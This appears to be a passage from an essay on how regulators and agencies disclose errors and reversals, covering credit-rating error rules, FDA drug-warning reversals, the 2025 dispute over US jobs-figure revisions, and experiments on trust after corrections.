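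The SEC adopted the rule in 2014. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.17g–8 Policies, procedures, and internal controls* (2020) requires agencies to have policies that ensure they promptly publish, on an easily accessible part of their website, "notice of the existence of a significant error" in a method or model if it "may result in a change to current credit ratings". The section doesn't define "significant", which leaves agencies some of the discretion that S&P wanted, and it sets no deadline for correcting the affected ratings. It is stricter about conflicts of interest. If an agency finds that a conflict influenced a rating, it must promptly revise or reaffirm the rating, and if it hasn't done so within 15 days, it must put the rating on watch and say why.

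The European Union's law goes further. An agency that becomes aware of errors in its methods, or in how it applied them, must "immediately" tell the borrowers affected and ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. Under the text, which the regulator reproduces in ESMA's *Article 8*, the agency must also:

- "publish those errors on its website" if they affect its ratings;
- "correct those errors in the rating methodologies";
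- review the affected ratings "no later than six months after the change", keep them under observation in the meantime, and re-rate them if the review shows that the error changed them.

ESMA's *Article 8(7)* (2023) explains that a mistake in a model's code counts as an error. If the error makes a review necessary, the agency has to report it even if no rating changes, and it can't wait until it announces new ratings to do so. ESMA also recommends that agencies mention in the announcement of a new rating that an error prompted the review.

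Under these rules, Moody's would have had to disclose the CPDO error in early 2007 and finish its review by mid-August, six months after it fixed the code. Its explanation in January 2008 would have gone against ESMA's advice. S&P corrected its mistake before publishing the downgrade, so neither set of rules would clearly have required a notice.

Some agencies now list their errors on a web page. CI Ratings (2026) promises to list any error that affects its ratings and to keep each notice online for at least 12 months. That is long enough to alert current users, but someone who studies an old rating later may not find the notice.

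Enforcement continued in July 2026, when ESMA (2026) fined Moody's German subsidiary €2.145 million for negligence in its reports to the regulator. Some ratings were missing from the data, and others remained there after they should have been withdrawn. One of the four breaches was that Moody's Germany had "no established process to correct errors in submissions". The errors didn't affect the ratings on Moody's own website, so this failure was much less serious than the one in 2007.

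Partnoy (2017) argues in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* that the American reforms as a whole have failed, and that the big agencies remain very profitable while providing little or no information. Requiring agencies to publish their errors can't make a poor rating method informative. The requirement also applies only to errors that an agency has found, and Moody's found its own because a bank's model happened to give different results.

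## Drug warnings added and withdrawn by the US Food and Drug Administration

Credit rating agencies put off reversals, partly because their shareholders punish reversals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell and what warnings the labels must carry. It can't avoid reversals as easily, because it approves every drug on incomplete evidence.

Trials before approval may involve only a few thousand people. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in one user in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it during its trials. The chance of seeing even one case is

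1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 26%,

so the drug will probably go on sale without anyone knowing about the reaction. Other harms appear only after years of use. Trials also tend to leave out people with other illnesses, and doctors later prescribe the drug to them.

The FDA's most prominent response to a newly suspected harm is a *boxed warning*, a notice inside a black border at the top of the prescribing information. According to *US postmarketed drug removals*, a boxed warning lets a company keep selling the drug while telling people about the risk, whereas a safety withdrawal means nobody can manage the risk well enough. Patients may not realize that the warning is the milder verdict. Steven Fleischman, president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, says he can spend 30 minutes explaining hormone therapy to a patient, who then reads the box at the pharmacy and gets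 scared.

### Speaking before the evidence is in

The FDA often has to decide whether to mention a possible harm before it knows whether the harm is real. In 2007 it began publishing "early communications" about unfinished safety reviews. Since 2010 it has published such news in a standard format, the Drug Safety Communication.

The FDA's (2016) notice about two stop-smoking drugs is typical. It first cites the earlier notice it updates. A dated announcement then gives the FDA's conclusion and what it is changing. Advice to patients comes next, and they can stop reading after the first page. The notice then summarizes the data, including the trial's design and results, so that doctors can check the numbers.

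The FDA also leaves old notices online and links them to newer ones. Its 2011 notice, *Chantix (varenicline) drug label now contains updated efficacy and safety information*, links near the top to a notice from December 2012. Someone who follows an old link can see what the agency used to think and that it has since published something newer.

A 2007 law also requires the FDA to publish a quarterly list of possible risks found in its database of side-effect reports. Each entry names the drug, the suspected harm and the status of the FDA's review. The agency states that listing a drug doesn't mean it has concluded that the drug causes the harm. It later adds the outcome, which may be a new label or no action. The list is a little like a credit rating agency's watch list, but it comes out on a schedule, so the FDA has less freedom to choose a convenient time to disclose a risk.

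But doctors and patients may react to a tentative warning as strongly as to a final verdict, as they did with varenicline.

### Varenicline: a warning and a trial to check it

Varenicline, which Pfizer sold as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. The FDA approved it in 2006, then received reports of users who had become aggressive, depressed or suicidal. It issued a public health advisory in 2008 and required a boxed warning in 2009.

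Reports like these can't show whether a drug caused the reported harm, because they have no comparison group and quitting smoking can itself affect mood. *Smoking Cessation and Hospitalized Patients* notes that nearly half of the people in the varenicline reports had a psychiatric history and that 42% were taking psychiatric drugs. But the possible harm included suicide, so it was reasonable to warn people before the evidence was firm.

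The FDA also ordered a trial that could prove its warning wrong. Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, which made another stop-smoking drug called bupropion (Zyban), had to test both drugs in a study known as EAGLES. It enrolled 8,144 smokers at 140 centres in 16 countries, about half of them with a stable psychiatric disorder. The researchers randomly assigned them to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo for 12 weeks and followed them for another 12. Neither the smokers nor the researchers knew who was getting which treatment. These are the shares who had significant psychiatric side effects:

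| | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric diagnosis | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 12.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 9.5% |

For people without a diagnosis, the result is reassuring, since those on the placebo did slightly worse than everyone else. For people with one, it is less clear. Each treatment group had roughly 1,020 of them, so the difference between varenicline and placebo, with its 95% margin of error, is about

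0.027 ± 1.96 × √((0.122 × 0.878 + 0.095 × 0.905) / 1,020) = 0.027 ± 0.027.

The true effect could therefore be anything from nothing to about five extra cases for every 100 people treated.

The FDA put the results to its outside advisers at a public meeting in September 2016, where, according to The Hospitalist, Pfizer and the agency interpreted the data differently. Ten advisers voted to remove the boxed warning, four to modify it and five to keep it. The FDA removed the boxed warning in December, writing that the risk was "lower than previously suspected". It kept a warning in the ordinary part of the label and added the trial's results.

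This was a good example of an evidence update because the FDA arranged for the new evidence when it issued the warning. But the trial, EAGLES, took seven years, and it also measured the benefit smokers missed if the warning deterred them from taking varenicline. Among people with no psychiatric diagnosis, 25% of those on varenicline stayed off cigarettes from week 9 to week 24, compared with 18% on the patch and 11% on the placebo.

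### Rosiglitazone: a second look at an old trial

The FDA had weaker evidence when it reversed itself on rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia. In 2007 a meta-analysis led by Steve Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, pooled the results of many trials and linked the drug to heart attacks. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher with rosiglitazone than without it (odds ratio 1.43, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the result was only just statistically significant.

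In 2010 the FDA restricted rosiglitazone so tightly that only a few thousand patients in special programmes still took it, according to AJMC's *FDA lifts Avandia restrictions but most find action moot*. Critics attacked GlaxoSmithKline's own large trial, RECORD, at an FDA advisory meeting that July. Researchers at the Duke Clinical Research Institute then independently reassessed the trial's data, including which patients had had a heart attack or stroke or had died of heart disease.

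The Duke team found no significant difference between rosiglitazone and standard diabetes drugs in the combined rate of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. MDedge's *FDA lifts rosiglitazone prescribing restrictions* reports that patients on rosiglitazone had fewer strokes and fewer deaths but more heart attacks, although chance could explain the extra heart attacks. Drug Topics' *FDA lifts some restrictions on diabetes drug Avandia* says the FDA's advisers generally agreed that the Duke team had done the work properly. In November 2013 the FDA announced it was lifting some of the restrictions, and in December 2015 it ended the drug's remaining special safety programme.

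It is still debatable whether the evidence justified this. In the FDA's favor, the 2007 result was borderline, and independent researchers had now checked a large trial and confirmed its main result. On the other side, AJMC's *FDA mea culpa part of a cautionary tale* reports that the Duke team itself pointed out that RECORD was unblinded. Doctors and patients knew who was taking rosiglitazone, which could have affected how they treated or reported symptoms. Reviewers could reclassify only the heart attacks that had been recorded, so they had no way to recover any that were missed. Heart attacks, the harm Nissen had reported, were also still somewhat more common with rosiglitazone in the re-examined data.

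In a announcement that eNews Park Forest (2013) reprinted, the FDA said accurately that the RECORD data "do not confirm" the 2007 signal. It also said that the trial showed no elevated risk of heart attack, which is too strong, because a difference that chance could explain may still be real. The evidence was good enough to loosen the restrictions but not to rule out the risk. Loosening them made little practical difference by then, since hardly anyone in the United States still took rosiglitazone.

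### Hormone therapy: a good trial and an overbroad warning

In the 1990s more than a quarter of American women took estrogen, alone or with a second hormone, progestin. It relieved the symptoms of menopause, and doctors assumed it also prevented heart disease and dementia. The Women's Health Initiative, a government-funded research programme, tested the assumption about heart disease in trials of more than 26,000 women.

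In 2002 the researchers stopped the trial of combined estrogen and progestin about three years early because the increase in breast cancer had passed a limit they had set in advance. For every 10,000 women taking the pills for a year, there were about eight extra cases of invasive breast cancer, eight extra strokes and seven extra cases of coronary heart disease, but five fewer hip fractures.

From 2003, the FDA put boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia on all estrogen products for menopause. This went well beyond the evidence, which came from a trial of one dose of particular pills. Vaginal creams carried the same warnings even though they deliver much less hormone. Many people also misread the trial as showing that the pills weren't worth taking for hot flashes, although the investigators said at the time that it hadn't shown this.

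Later analyses separated the women by age. One from September 2025 found no added heart risk for women in their 50s who took estrogen-based drugs, but a higher risk for women in their 70s. The data for women in their 60s were unclear. By then, medical groups had long been asking the FDA to remove the boxed warning from low-dose vaginal estrogen.

### The November 2025 decision

On November 10, 2025, the FDA announced that it would remove the risks of heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warnings on more than 20 hormone products. It kept the boxed warning that estrogen taken alone can cause cancer in the lining of the uterus. *FDA initiates removal of black box warnings from menopausal hormone replacement therapy*, a fact sheet from the FDA's parent department, HHS, said that labels would advise women to start treatment before age 60 or within ten years of menopause. Information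 about heart disease and breast cancer would move further down the labels.

The new labels were in some ways better than the old ones. JoAnn Manson of Harvard, whose research had helped lead to the warnings, told the Associated Press that removing them was a good step because the boxed warning was "really one size fits all". But the FDA took much less care with this decision than it had with varenicline.

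Perrone (2025) reported in *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* that the FDA never convened an advisory committee. Instead, its commissioner, Marty Makary, invited a dozen doctors and researchers to a meeting in July. They overwhelmingly favoured the drugs, and many consulted for drugmakers or prescribed hormones. Makary had already praised hormone therapy in a book, and he dismissed formal committees as "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted and very expensive".

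A formal committee would have had to announce its meeting, keep minutes and disclose its members' conflicts of interest. Critics said in Inside Health Policy's *FDA To Proceed With ‘Expert Panels’ Amid HRT Conflict Concerns* that informal panels don't have to. The FDA answered that it had also reviewed the scientific literature and taken public comments. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the decision rested on "opinion, not additional safety data", which goes too far because the analyses by age were real evidence. But without a public hearing, readers had no good way to tell how much the evidence and the commissioner's earlier views had each influenced the decision.

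Makary and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. also overstated the drugs' benefits, claiming that hormone therapy reduced Alzheimer's disease by 35%. FactCheck.org's *Makary, RFK Jr. Exaggerate Chronic Disease Benefits of Menopausal Hormone Therapy* traced the figure to a 1996 study of one retirement community in California. Three recent studies, each with at least 60,000 participants, had found a higher risk. No major medical society recommends hormones to prevent heart disease or dementia.

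In 2025, Makary and Kennedy also played down the 2002 breast cancer result by saying that it wasn't statistically significant. This was true of the first paper, which left out the trial's last few months because the researchers hadn't finished processing the data. In 2003 they replaced that preliminary result with the full analysis, which showed a statistically significant 24% increase in breast cancer with the combined pills. Follow-ups at 13 and 20 years confirmed an increase. Women who took estrogen alone had less breast cancer than those on the placebo.

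The FDA would have been more credible if it had explained the reason for each change separately. Removing the boxed warning from vaginal estrogen creams was close to a correction, because the original trial hadn't included them. Changing the advice on hormone therapy for women in their 50s was an update based on newer evidence. The FDA announced both changes together, along with claims of long-term benefits that the evidence didn't support.

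### What followed in 2026

In February 2026 the FDA approved new labels for the first six products and said 29 companies had proposed changes. Kennedy said the decision showed a willingness to "correct course when the evidence demands it".

On October 30 the agency approved three more label changes, all for estrogen patches. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026), relaying a report in The Guardian, noted that the FDA again convened no advisory committee and that officials said they could provide the supporting evidence later. The evidence should come no later than the safety verdict, because otherwise doctors have to act on the verdict before they can check it. Reshma Ramachandran, a health researcher at Yale, warned that such broad changes could make the risks harder to notice for women who have had hormone-sensitive cancers.

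Meanwhile, more women wanted estrogen patches. The supply nearly doubled in a year, according to Urology Times (2026), but some pharmacies still ran out. CBS News' *Estrogen patch shortage prompts doctors, lawmakers to seek FDA action* (2026) reported that by September some patients and doctors were asking the FDA to declare a shortage. At the end of October, the health department acknowledged local problems but said it knew of no imminent national shortage.

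### What warnings do to prescriptions

The best record of a warning's effects comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to former members of the US armed forces. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration Drug Safety Communications* counted how many of its patients used varenicline in each quarter:

| Time | Patients using varenicline |
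|---|---|
| Early 2008, around the FDA's first advisory | 32,581 |
| Within a year of the advisory | 10,182 |
| Around the boxed warning, July 2009 | 10,980 |
| A year after the boxed warning | 8,946 |
| Early 2014, the lowest point | 5,990 |
| Around the publication of EAGLES, mid-2016 | 9,251 |
| A year after EAGLES | 13,199 |
| Late 2018, two years after the FDA removed the box | 18,909 |

Most of the drop in use came before the boxed warning. Use fell by 69% within a year of the 2008 advisory, and by only another 19% in the year after the boxed warning. Nationally, prescriptions fell by about three quarters between late 2007 and early 2014. *Smoking Cessation and Hospitalized Patients* attributes this to the boxed warning, but the decline began more than a year before the FDA required one. Prescriptions for hormone therapy also fell sharply after the 2002 trial results, before the FDA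 added its warnings. News of a danger may already have caused most of the drop in use by the time a regulator issues its formal verdict.

Use of varenicline recovered slowly. At the end of 2018, two years after the FDA removed the boxed warning, 42% fewer veterans were using the drug than at its peak. The peak may not be a fair standard, because varenicline was new in 2008 and some of the early enthusiasm might have faded anyway. The number of veterans using nicotine replacement had also risen by 72% over the decade, and some of them may have had no reason to switch back. Removing the warning can't explain the whole recovery, because use had already grown by about half between early 2014 and the publication of EAGLES.

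Removing the warning had no visible benefit in Kansas. *Utilization of varenicline among Kansas Medicaid enrollees* examined prescriptions for people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Prescriptions had been rising before the warning was removed in December 2016 and levelled off afterwards, although the change was small enough to be due to chance.

Gaballa and colleagues estimate that the fall in varenicline prescriptions led to 17,000 avoidable deaths a year from heart disease and stroke between 2009 and 2016. The number is very uncertain because it depends on how many smokers would have quit with varenicline but failed without it, but EAGLES makes it likely that some would have.

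However, removing a warning can quickly increase a drug's use. In 2011 the FDA dropped a boxed warning about liver damage from ambrisentan, a drug for high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. *Removing the FDA’s Boxed Hepatotoxicity Warning and Liver Function Testing Requirement for Ambrisentan* found that use immediately rose by 1.5 patients per million, as much as it had previously grown in ten months. Use of bosentan, a rival drug, did not jump significantly. But the FDA had also stopped requiring regular liver tests for ambrisentan, which made the drug easier to take, so removing the warning may not explain the whole rise.

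The effects of adding a warning also vary. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* reports that use of the drug fell steadily after a boxed warning about psychiatric effects, although nobody has shown that the drug causes these effects. *Fluoroquinolone prescribing to older adults following FDA boxed warnings* found no detectable effect on prescribing of fluoroquinolones, a group of antibiotics. Doctors were already prescribing fewer of them before the 2016 warning, and the trend afterwards was similar to that for a comparable group of antibiotics.

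Demand for estrogen patches rose within months of the 2026 label changes, far faster than varenicline use recovered. But the health secretary and the head of the FDA had publicly promoted hormone therapy that winter, and no one did the same for varenicline. The new labels probably account for only part of the increase.

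## US jobs figures and the dismissal of the statistics chief in 2025

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes monthly jobs figures and revises them on a schedule it announces in advance, whether the news is good or bad for the government. The FDA, by contrast, decides case by case when to change a drug's warning. The BLS's schedule did not protect it in August 2025, when President Donald Trump called its figures rigged and dismissed its commissioner hours after a large downward revision.

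### Why each month gets several estimates

Every month BLS asks more than 600,000 workplaces how many people are on their payrolls. To turn the answers into an estimate, it calculates the rate of job growth at the workplaces that replied both this month and last, applies it to last month's total, and adds a forecast for businesses that have just opened or closed, which the survey can't measure. It then adjusts the result for the season (Decker, *Measuring Payroll Employment*, 2026).

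BLS publishes a first estimate about three weeks after the period it asks about, and revises it in each of the next two months. One reason is late replies. BLS's *Why are there revisions to jobs numbers?* (2013) explains that a revision generally means the late businesses fared differently from the early ones. Suppose the early replies cover 60% of the surveyed jobs and show growth of 0.1%. With about 160 million jobs in the country, the first estimate is a gain of 160,000. If the late replies then show a fall of 0.05%, growth for the whole sample is

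0.6 × 0.1% − 0.4 × 0.05% = 0.04%,

and the estimate drops to 64,000. The estimated number of jobs has changed by less than a tenth of a percent, but the headline figure has fallen by more than half.

The estimates also change because BLS recalculates its seasonal adjustments every month as new data arrive. The first estimate for July 2025 was a gain of 73,000 jobs, but the raw count, which falls every July, had fallen by 1,066,000. The adjustment therefore added more than 1.1 million jobs, and a 5% error in it would be about 57,000 jobs.

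Once a year, BLS also checks the survey against state unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly all employers. Each February it replaces the total for the previous March with the fuller count and spreads the difference evenly over the twelve months up to that March. In *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*, Berger (2026) gives the example of a 960,000 revision, which works out at 80,000 a month. This method corrects the year's total but doesn't show which months were wrong.

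BLS keeps every first, second and third estimate since 1979 in a public archive. These are the entries for two months in 2025:

| Published | Jobs added in May | Jobs added in June |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | 139,000 | |
| Early July | 144,000 | 147,000 |
| August 1 | 19,000 | 14,000 |
| Early September | | −13,000 |

The May 2025 figure isn't final yet. A preliminary check against tax records, published in August 2026, lowered the total for March 2026 by 79,000. If that number holds, BLS will lower the May figure by about another 6,600 jobs in February 2027, not counting any new seasonal adjustment.

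### August 1, 2025

The commissioner lost her job over a revision that combined two scheduled updates. The third estimate for May lowered that month's job growth by 125,000, and the second estimate for June lowered that month's by 133,000. The same report put July's gain at only 73,000.

BLS's archive also gives the figures before seasonal adjustment, so outsiders can estimate what caused the 258,000 revision. The unadjusted figures for May and June fell by 182,000, which means new and corrected survey replies caused about 70% of the revision and recalculated seasonal adjustments caused the rest. Replies account for all of June's fall but less than a quarter of May's.

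Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. She had taken office under President Joe Biden after the Senate confirmed her in 2024. In posts quoted in Axios' *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* (2025), Trump called the revision "a major mistake", complained that earlier revisions that year had gone "always to the negative", and said that in his opinion the new figures were "RIGGED" to make Republicans look bad. He also accused McEntarfer of faking the figures before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate.

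The revision reflected new evidence, not a mistake, because BLS had made the first estimates by its usual method from the replies it had at the time.

### The administration's case

The White House had a stronger case that BLS data were unreliable than that they were rigged. Stephen Miran, its top economist, told Axios that BLS needed "fresh eyes" because of its huge revisions. On September 9, BLS announced that tax records showed 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than it had estimated. According to PolitiFact, the White House treated this as justification for the dismissal and as proof that Biden had managed the economy badly. Levin (2025) reported in *The Big BLS Revision Isn't a Conspiracy* that Vice President JD Vance said it was hard to overstate how "useless" BLS data had become.

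The jobs figures had become less reliable, though "useless" is far too strong a word for them. Decker, an economist at the Federal Reserve, finds that monthly revisions were on average more than twice as large in 2020–2025 as in 2015–2019, and persistently negative in recent years. Fewer businesses now agree to take part in the survey. The annual revision for March 2025 was the largest relative to employment since 2009, although no annual revision in the past 20 years has reached 1% of private-sector jobs.

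Horrigan (2025), in *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning*, agreed that the large revisions were worrying, but because of what they implied about the economy, not because anyone had manipulated them. Horrigan, who heads an employment research institute, argued that BLS needed more resources. In June 2026 the Labor Department's inspector general reported that BLS had also made mistakes of a different kind, releasing inflation and employment data at improper times in 2024 (Revell, 2026, *BLS took steps to fix data release failures*). Those mistakes justify tighter procedures, but they are not evidence that the numbers were false.

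### Did past revisions favour a party?

Economist Writing Every Day's *BLS Has Been Getting Better at Estimating Jobs* (2025) points out that it isn't obvious what a biased revision would look like. A downward revision is bad news for the president on the day it appears, but it also means that the first estimate, which usually gets more attention, made the president look better than it should have. Trump's two accusations relied on different readings, one that the downward revisions of 2025 hurt the sitting president and the other that the overestimates of 2024 helped the sitting president's party.

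On either reading, a lean toward one party should show up as a difference between presidents. This table, calculated from BLS's archive, compares the third estimate with the first. Like Decker's analysis, it leaves out November and December, when the annual revision distorts the comparison, and March and April 2020, the two most extreme months of the pandemic. It also leaves out two months of 2003 that have no comparable figures.

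| Years and president | Average revision | Months revised down |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2008, Bush (Republican) | +5,000 | 38 of 78 |
| 2009–2016, Obama (Democrat) | +15,000 | 28 of 80 |
| 2017–2020, Trump (Republican) | +14,000 | 18 of 38 |
| 2021–2024, Biden (Democrat) | +5,000 | 21 of 40 |
| January–September 2025, Trump (Republican) | −61,000 | 9 of 9 |

Before 2025 there is no sign of a partisan lean, since the two Democrats' averages are almost the same as the two Republicans'. The Daily Economy's *Are the BLS and Other Government Statistical Agencies Partisan?* reached a similar conclusion by comparing first estimates with final ones since 2000. It found five errors larger than 0.5%. One coincided with the start of a recession and another with the start of the pandemic. The other three did not consistently help either party.

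Trump was right that the 2025 revisions had all been negative, and a run of revisions in one direction needs an explanation. But the run began under Biden. Revisions averaged +108,000 in 2021, as the economy recovered from the pandemic, then turned negative and averaged −42,000 in 2023 and −34,000 in 2024. They were also strongly negative in 2008, as the economy fell into recession. The state of the economy therefore seems to matter more than the president's party. The run continued after McEntarfer's dismissal, with later estimates for July, August and September 2025 all lower than the first ones, though July's by only 1,000.

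An average could still hide manipulation at a crucial moment, such as just before an election. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) quotes Trump naming two cases, an overestimate of 818,000 jobs for March 2024 and another of 112,000 for that August and September. BLS had disclosed both before the vote. Washington Examiner's *Fact check* notes that BLS announced the 818,000 in August 2024, at the height of the campaign. That was a preliminary estimate, and BLS didn't change its published totals until February 2025. The 112,000 is the sum of two downward revisions in the archive, 81,000 for August and 31,000 for September. BLS published them on November 1, four days before the election, in a report that one analyst called a "gut punch" for Harris because it also put October's gain at only 12,000.

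BLS had also revised its figures upward under Biden. In August 2022, before the midterm elections, it announced that it had undercounted jobs by 462,000 over the year to March, according to the John Locke Foundation.

The strongest remaining evidence for Trump's charge is the downward revision of 911,000 jobs, because BLS announced it ten months after the election and most of it covered Biden's last year in office. First estimates during the campaign probably made the economy look stronger than it was. But they did the same for Trump in 2025, which is hard to explain if BLS was trying to help Democrats.

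Some of BLS's defenders pointed to its incentives instead. Marginal Revolution's *In which ways is the BLS biased?* (2025) argues that its real bias is toward following procedure, and that its work has too many steps and checks for anyone to alter the figures to favor a party. The Daily Economy adds that a statistics agency has to look neutral to protect its budget. The dismissal on August 1 weakened this second argument, because an agency whose head can be fired over unfavorable figures has a new reason to avoid them.

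### What has happened since

So far BLS has kept publishing unfavourable figures. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised BLS, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. A longtime deputy, William Wiatrowski, ran the bureau until the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist since 2015, by 51 votes to 47 on August 7, 2026. Hours before the vote, BLS had published its largest downward revisions since McEntarfer's dismissal, according to Mutikani (2026), *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*. The revisions totalled 103,000 jobs for May and June, and BLS reported a loss of 23,000 jobs in July, according to headlines listed by 李 in *美国非农就业初步下修7.9万人*, a Chinese market report. On December 4 BLS reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November and took 78,000 off its figures for September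 and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

The annual revisions have shrunk. Baker (2026), in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*, gives the last three:

| Year ending | Annual revision |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | −598,000 |
| March 2025 | −898,000 |
| March 2026 | −79,000 (preliminary) |

BLS initially put the first of these overestimates at 818,000 jobs, the figure Trump cited, which was 220,000 too high. The preliminary figure for 2026 may also change.

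BLS also changed its method in February 2026. Its monthly forecast for new and closed businesses used to rely entirely on past patterns, but now also accounts for current growth at the businesses in the survey. BLS had tried this on some of its 2024 estimates and found it made the next annual revision about 200,000 jobs smaller. Decker warns that the new method could also exaggerate random movements in the survey. Matsumoto has promised that career staff will approve any further changes, and that BLS will announce them in advance along with the supporting research.

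The 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 disrupted the schedule. BLS never published a second estimate for September or a first one for October, and for the first time, one month has no unemployment rate. The archive marks these gaps. The bureau has also lost many experienced staff, and more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. Erica Groshen, who led BLS from 2013 to 2017, told Mutikani that she was much less worried about Matsumoto's appointment than she had been about Antoni's nomination. But she fears that the administration will strip statisticians of job protections, which she thinks would undermine trust.

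Groshen also co-wrote *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, which found that measures of uncertainty about economic policy rose sharply after McEntarfer's dismissal. From this, Bloom and colleagues estimate that keeping official statistics trustworthy is worth about $25 for every dollar of BLS's budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it should be treated as rough because a bad jobs report on the same day could also have raised uncertainty. The uncertainty measures also don't show whether Republicans and Democrats now trust the figures differently.

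The president called BLS biased despite its fixed schedule, and the administration was not persuaded by the archive. But anyone else could use the archive to test the charge and find the part of it that was true. Readers could not test Arena's recalculated scores for Claude Fable 5 in the same way, because the log entry left out the figures. BLS also has an advantage that few AI evaluators share, because tax records give it a nearly complete count of jobs within about a year.

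## Experiments on trust after corrections and reversals

BLS's archive can't show how many people trusted the jobs figures less after August 2025, but researchers can isolate a reversal's effect on trust by randomly choosing who hears about it. Most of the relevant experiments come from journalism, science and public health, and none of those described here tested trust in an AI evaluator.

Researchers often report the size of an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

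### What a retraction costs a news outlet

Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, showed 2,862 Americans an imitation Twitter feed. It included a story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC about a man who had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State. The participants then saw a second feed. A random draw decided whether it contained a retraction in which CBC admitted that its reporting "fell short of our standards", a tweet from a critic asking why anyone had published such an unreliable source, both messages or neither. These are the effects on two four-point scales, compared with people who saw neither message:

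| Second feed | Accuracy of belief | Trust in CBC |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Criticism | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction, then criticism | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Criticism, then retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The retraction sharply reduced belief in the claim. Among people who saw neither message, 63% thought the claim was somewhat or very accurate, compared with 53% of those who saw only the criticism and 19% of those who saw only the retraction.

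The loss of trust was small, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.12, compared with 0.91 for the gain in accuracy. If trust scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the retraction trusted CBC more than about 45% of those who saw neither message did. If the retraction had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

Even so, an outlet that cared only about its reputation might decide to keep quiet. Retracting before the critic spoke didn't measurably reduce the damage, and retracting afterwards increased it by about 0.08 points compared with leaving the criticism unanswered. But the critic in this experiment only raised a question. Someone who finds a mistake in an AI test can often prove it, and the experiment doesn't show how much staying silent would then damage an organisation's reputation.

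Trust fell most among people who had trusted the media most. If the same is true of AI evaluators, a correction will reduce trust most among their most loyal readers. The experiment used a single story that few Americans cared about, from an outlet few knew well, and it measured trust immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether the loss lasts.

### Scientists who admit that a result failed

People seem to judge scientists more kindly. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults to rate the ability and ethics of "Researcher X", who had published an interesting result. The same people then rated X again after each of eight possible sequels. Four of them changed the ratings by these amounts, in units of *d*:

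| What happened next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher repeated the study and confirmed the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X repeated the study, failed to confirm the result and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X repeated the study, failed to confirm the result and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on to other questions without checking | −0.50 | −0.40 |

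When X published the failure, people's opinion of X's ability rose as much as when somebody else confirmed the result, and their opinion of X's ethics rose more, even though they believed less in the result itself. They judged X most harshly for never checking. An AI evaluator that never rechecks its verdicts will seldom be judged that harshly, because readers don't usually know which verdicts it has rechecked.

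These ratings probably overstate how favorably people would view real scientists who admit failure. Each participant rated all eight sequels and could compare them, which may have exaggerated the differences. X also had no name, field or past, so participants may have answered based on how they thought a scientist should behave.

Working scientists gave similar answers. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (2015), Fetterman and Sassenberg asked 281 published researchers, mostly psychologists, to imagine that another laboratory had twice failed to reproduce a prominent finding. In the scenario, the finding's author either admitted online that they were probably wrong or insisted that the effect was real. The researchers rated the damage to the author's reputation on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the most damaging. The average rating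 was 2.09 for authors who admitted it and 2.38 for those who didn't, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

Other participants imagined the failed finding was their own. They expected more damage, 2.87 on average compared with 2.24 for somebody else's finding, and thought admitting the mistake would make almost no difference. If evaluators' staff overestimate the damage in the same way, they will be too reluctant to publish corrections. However, many participants came through Twitter, where supporters of replication were active, so the sample may have been unusually sympathetic to people who admit mistakes.

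Fetterman and Sassenberg compared admission only with denial, so they couldn't tell whether admission had helped or denial had hurt. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, added a neutral condition. In part of their second study, 288 German-speaking participants read an interview with a psychologist about one of his earlier findings. He either said he now had doubts about it, said he had none and considered it definite, or didn't mention doubts. On a six-point scale of integrity and goodwill, he averaged 5.00 when he expressed doubts, 4.79 when he didn't mention them and 4.23 when he denied having any. The gap between the first two could easily be chance, so most of the difference between expressing and denying doubts came from denial lowering his ratings.

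A promise to improve did raise trust. In three versions of another interview, a psychologist said he would adopt reforms such as publishing his data, said he wouldn't, or said he was undecided. Participants rated his integrity and goodwill at 4.98, 4.03 and 4.38, respectively. Most participants were students or graduates, who may value such reforms more than other people do.

### Why the results differ

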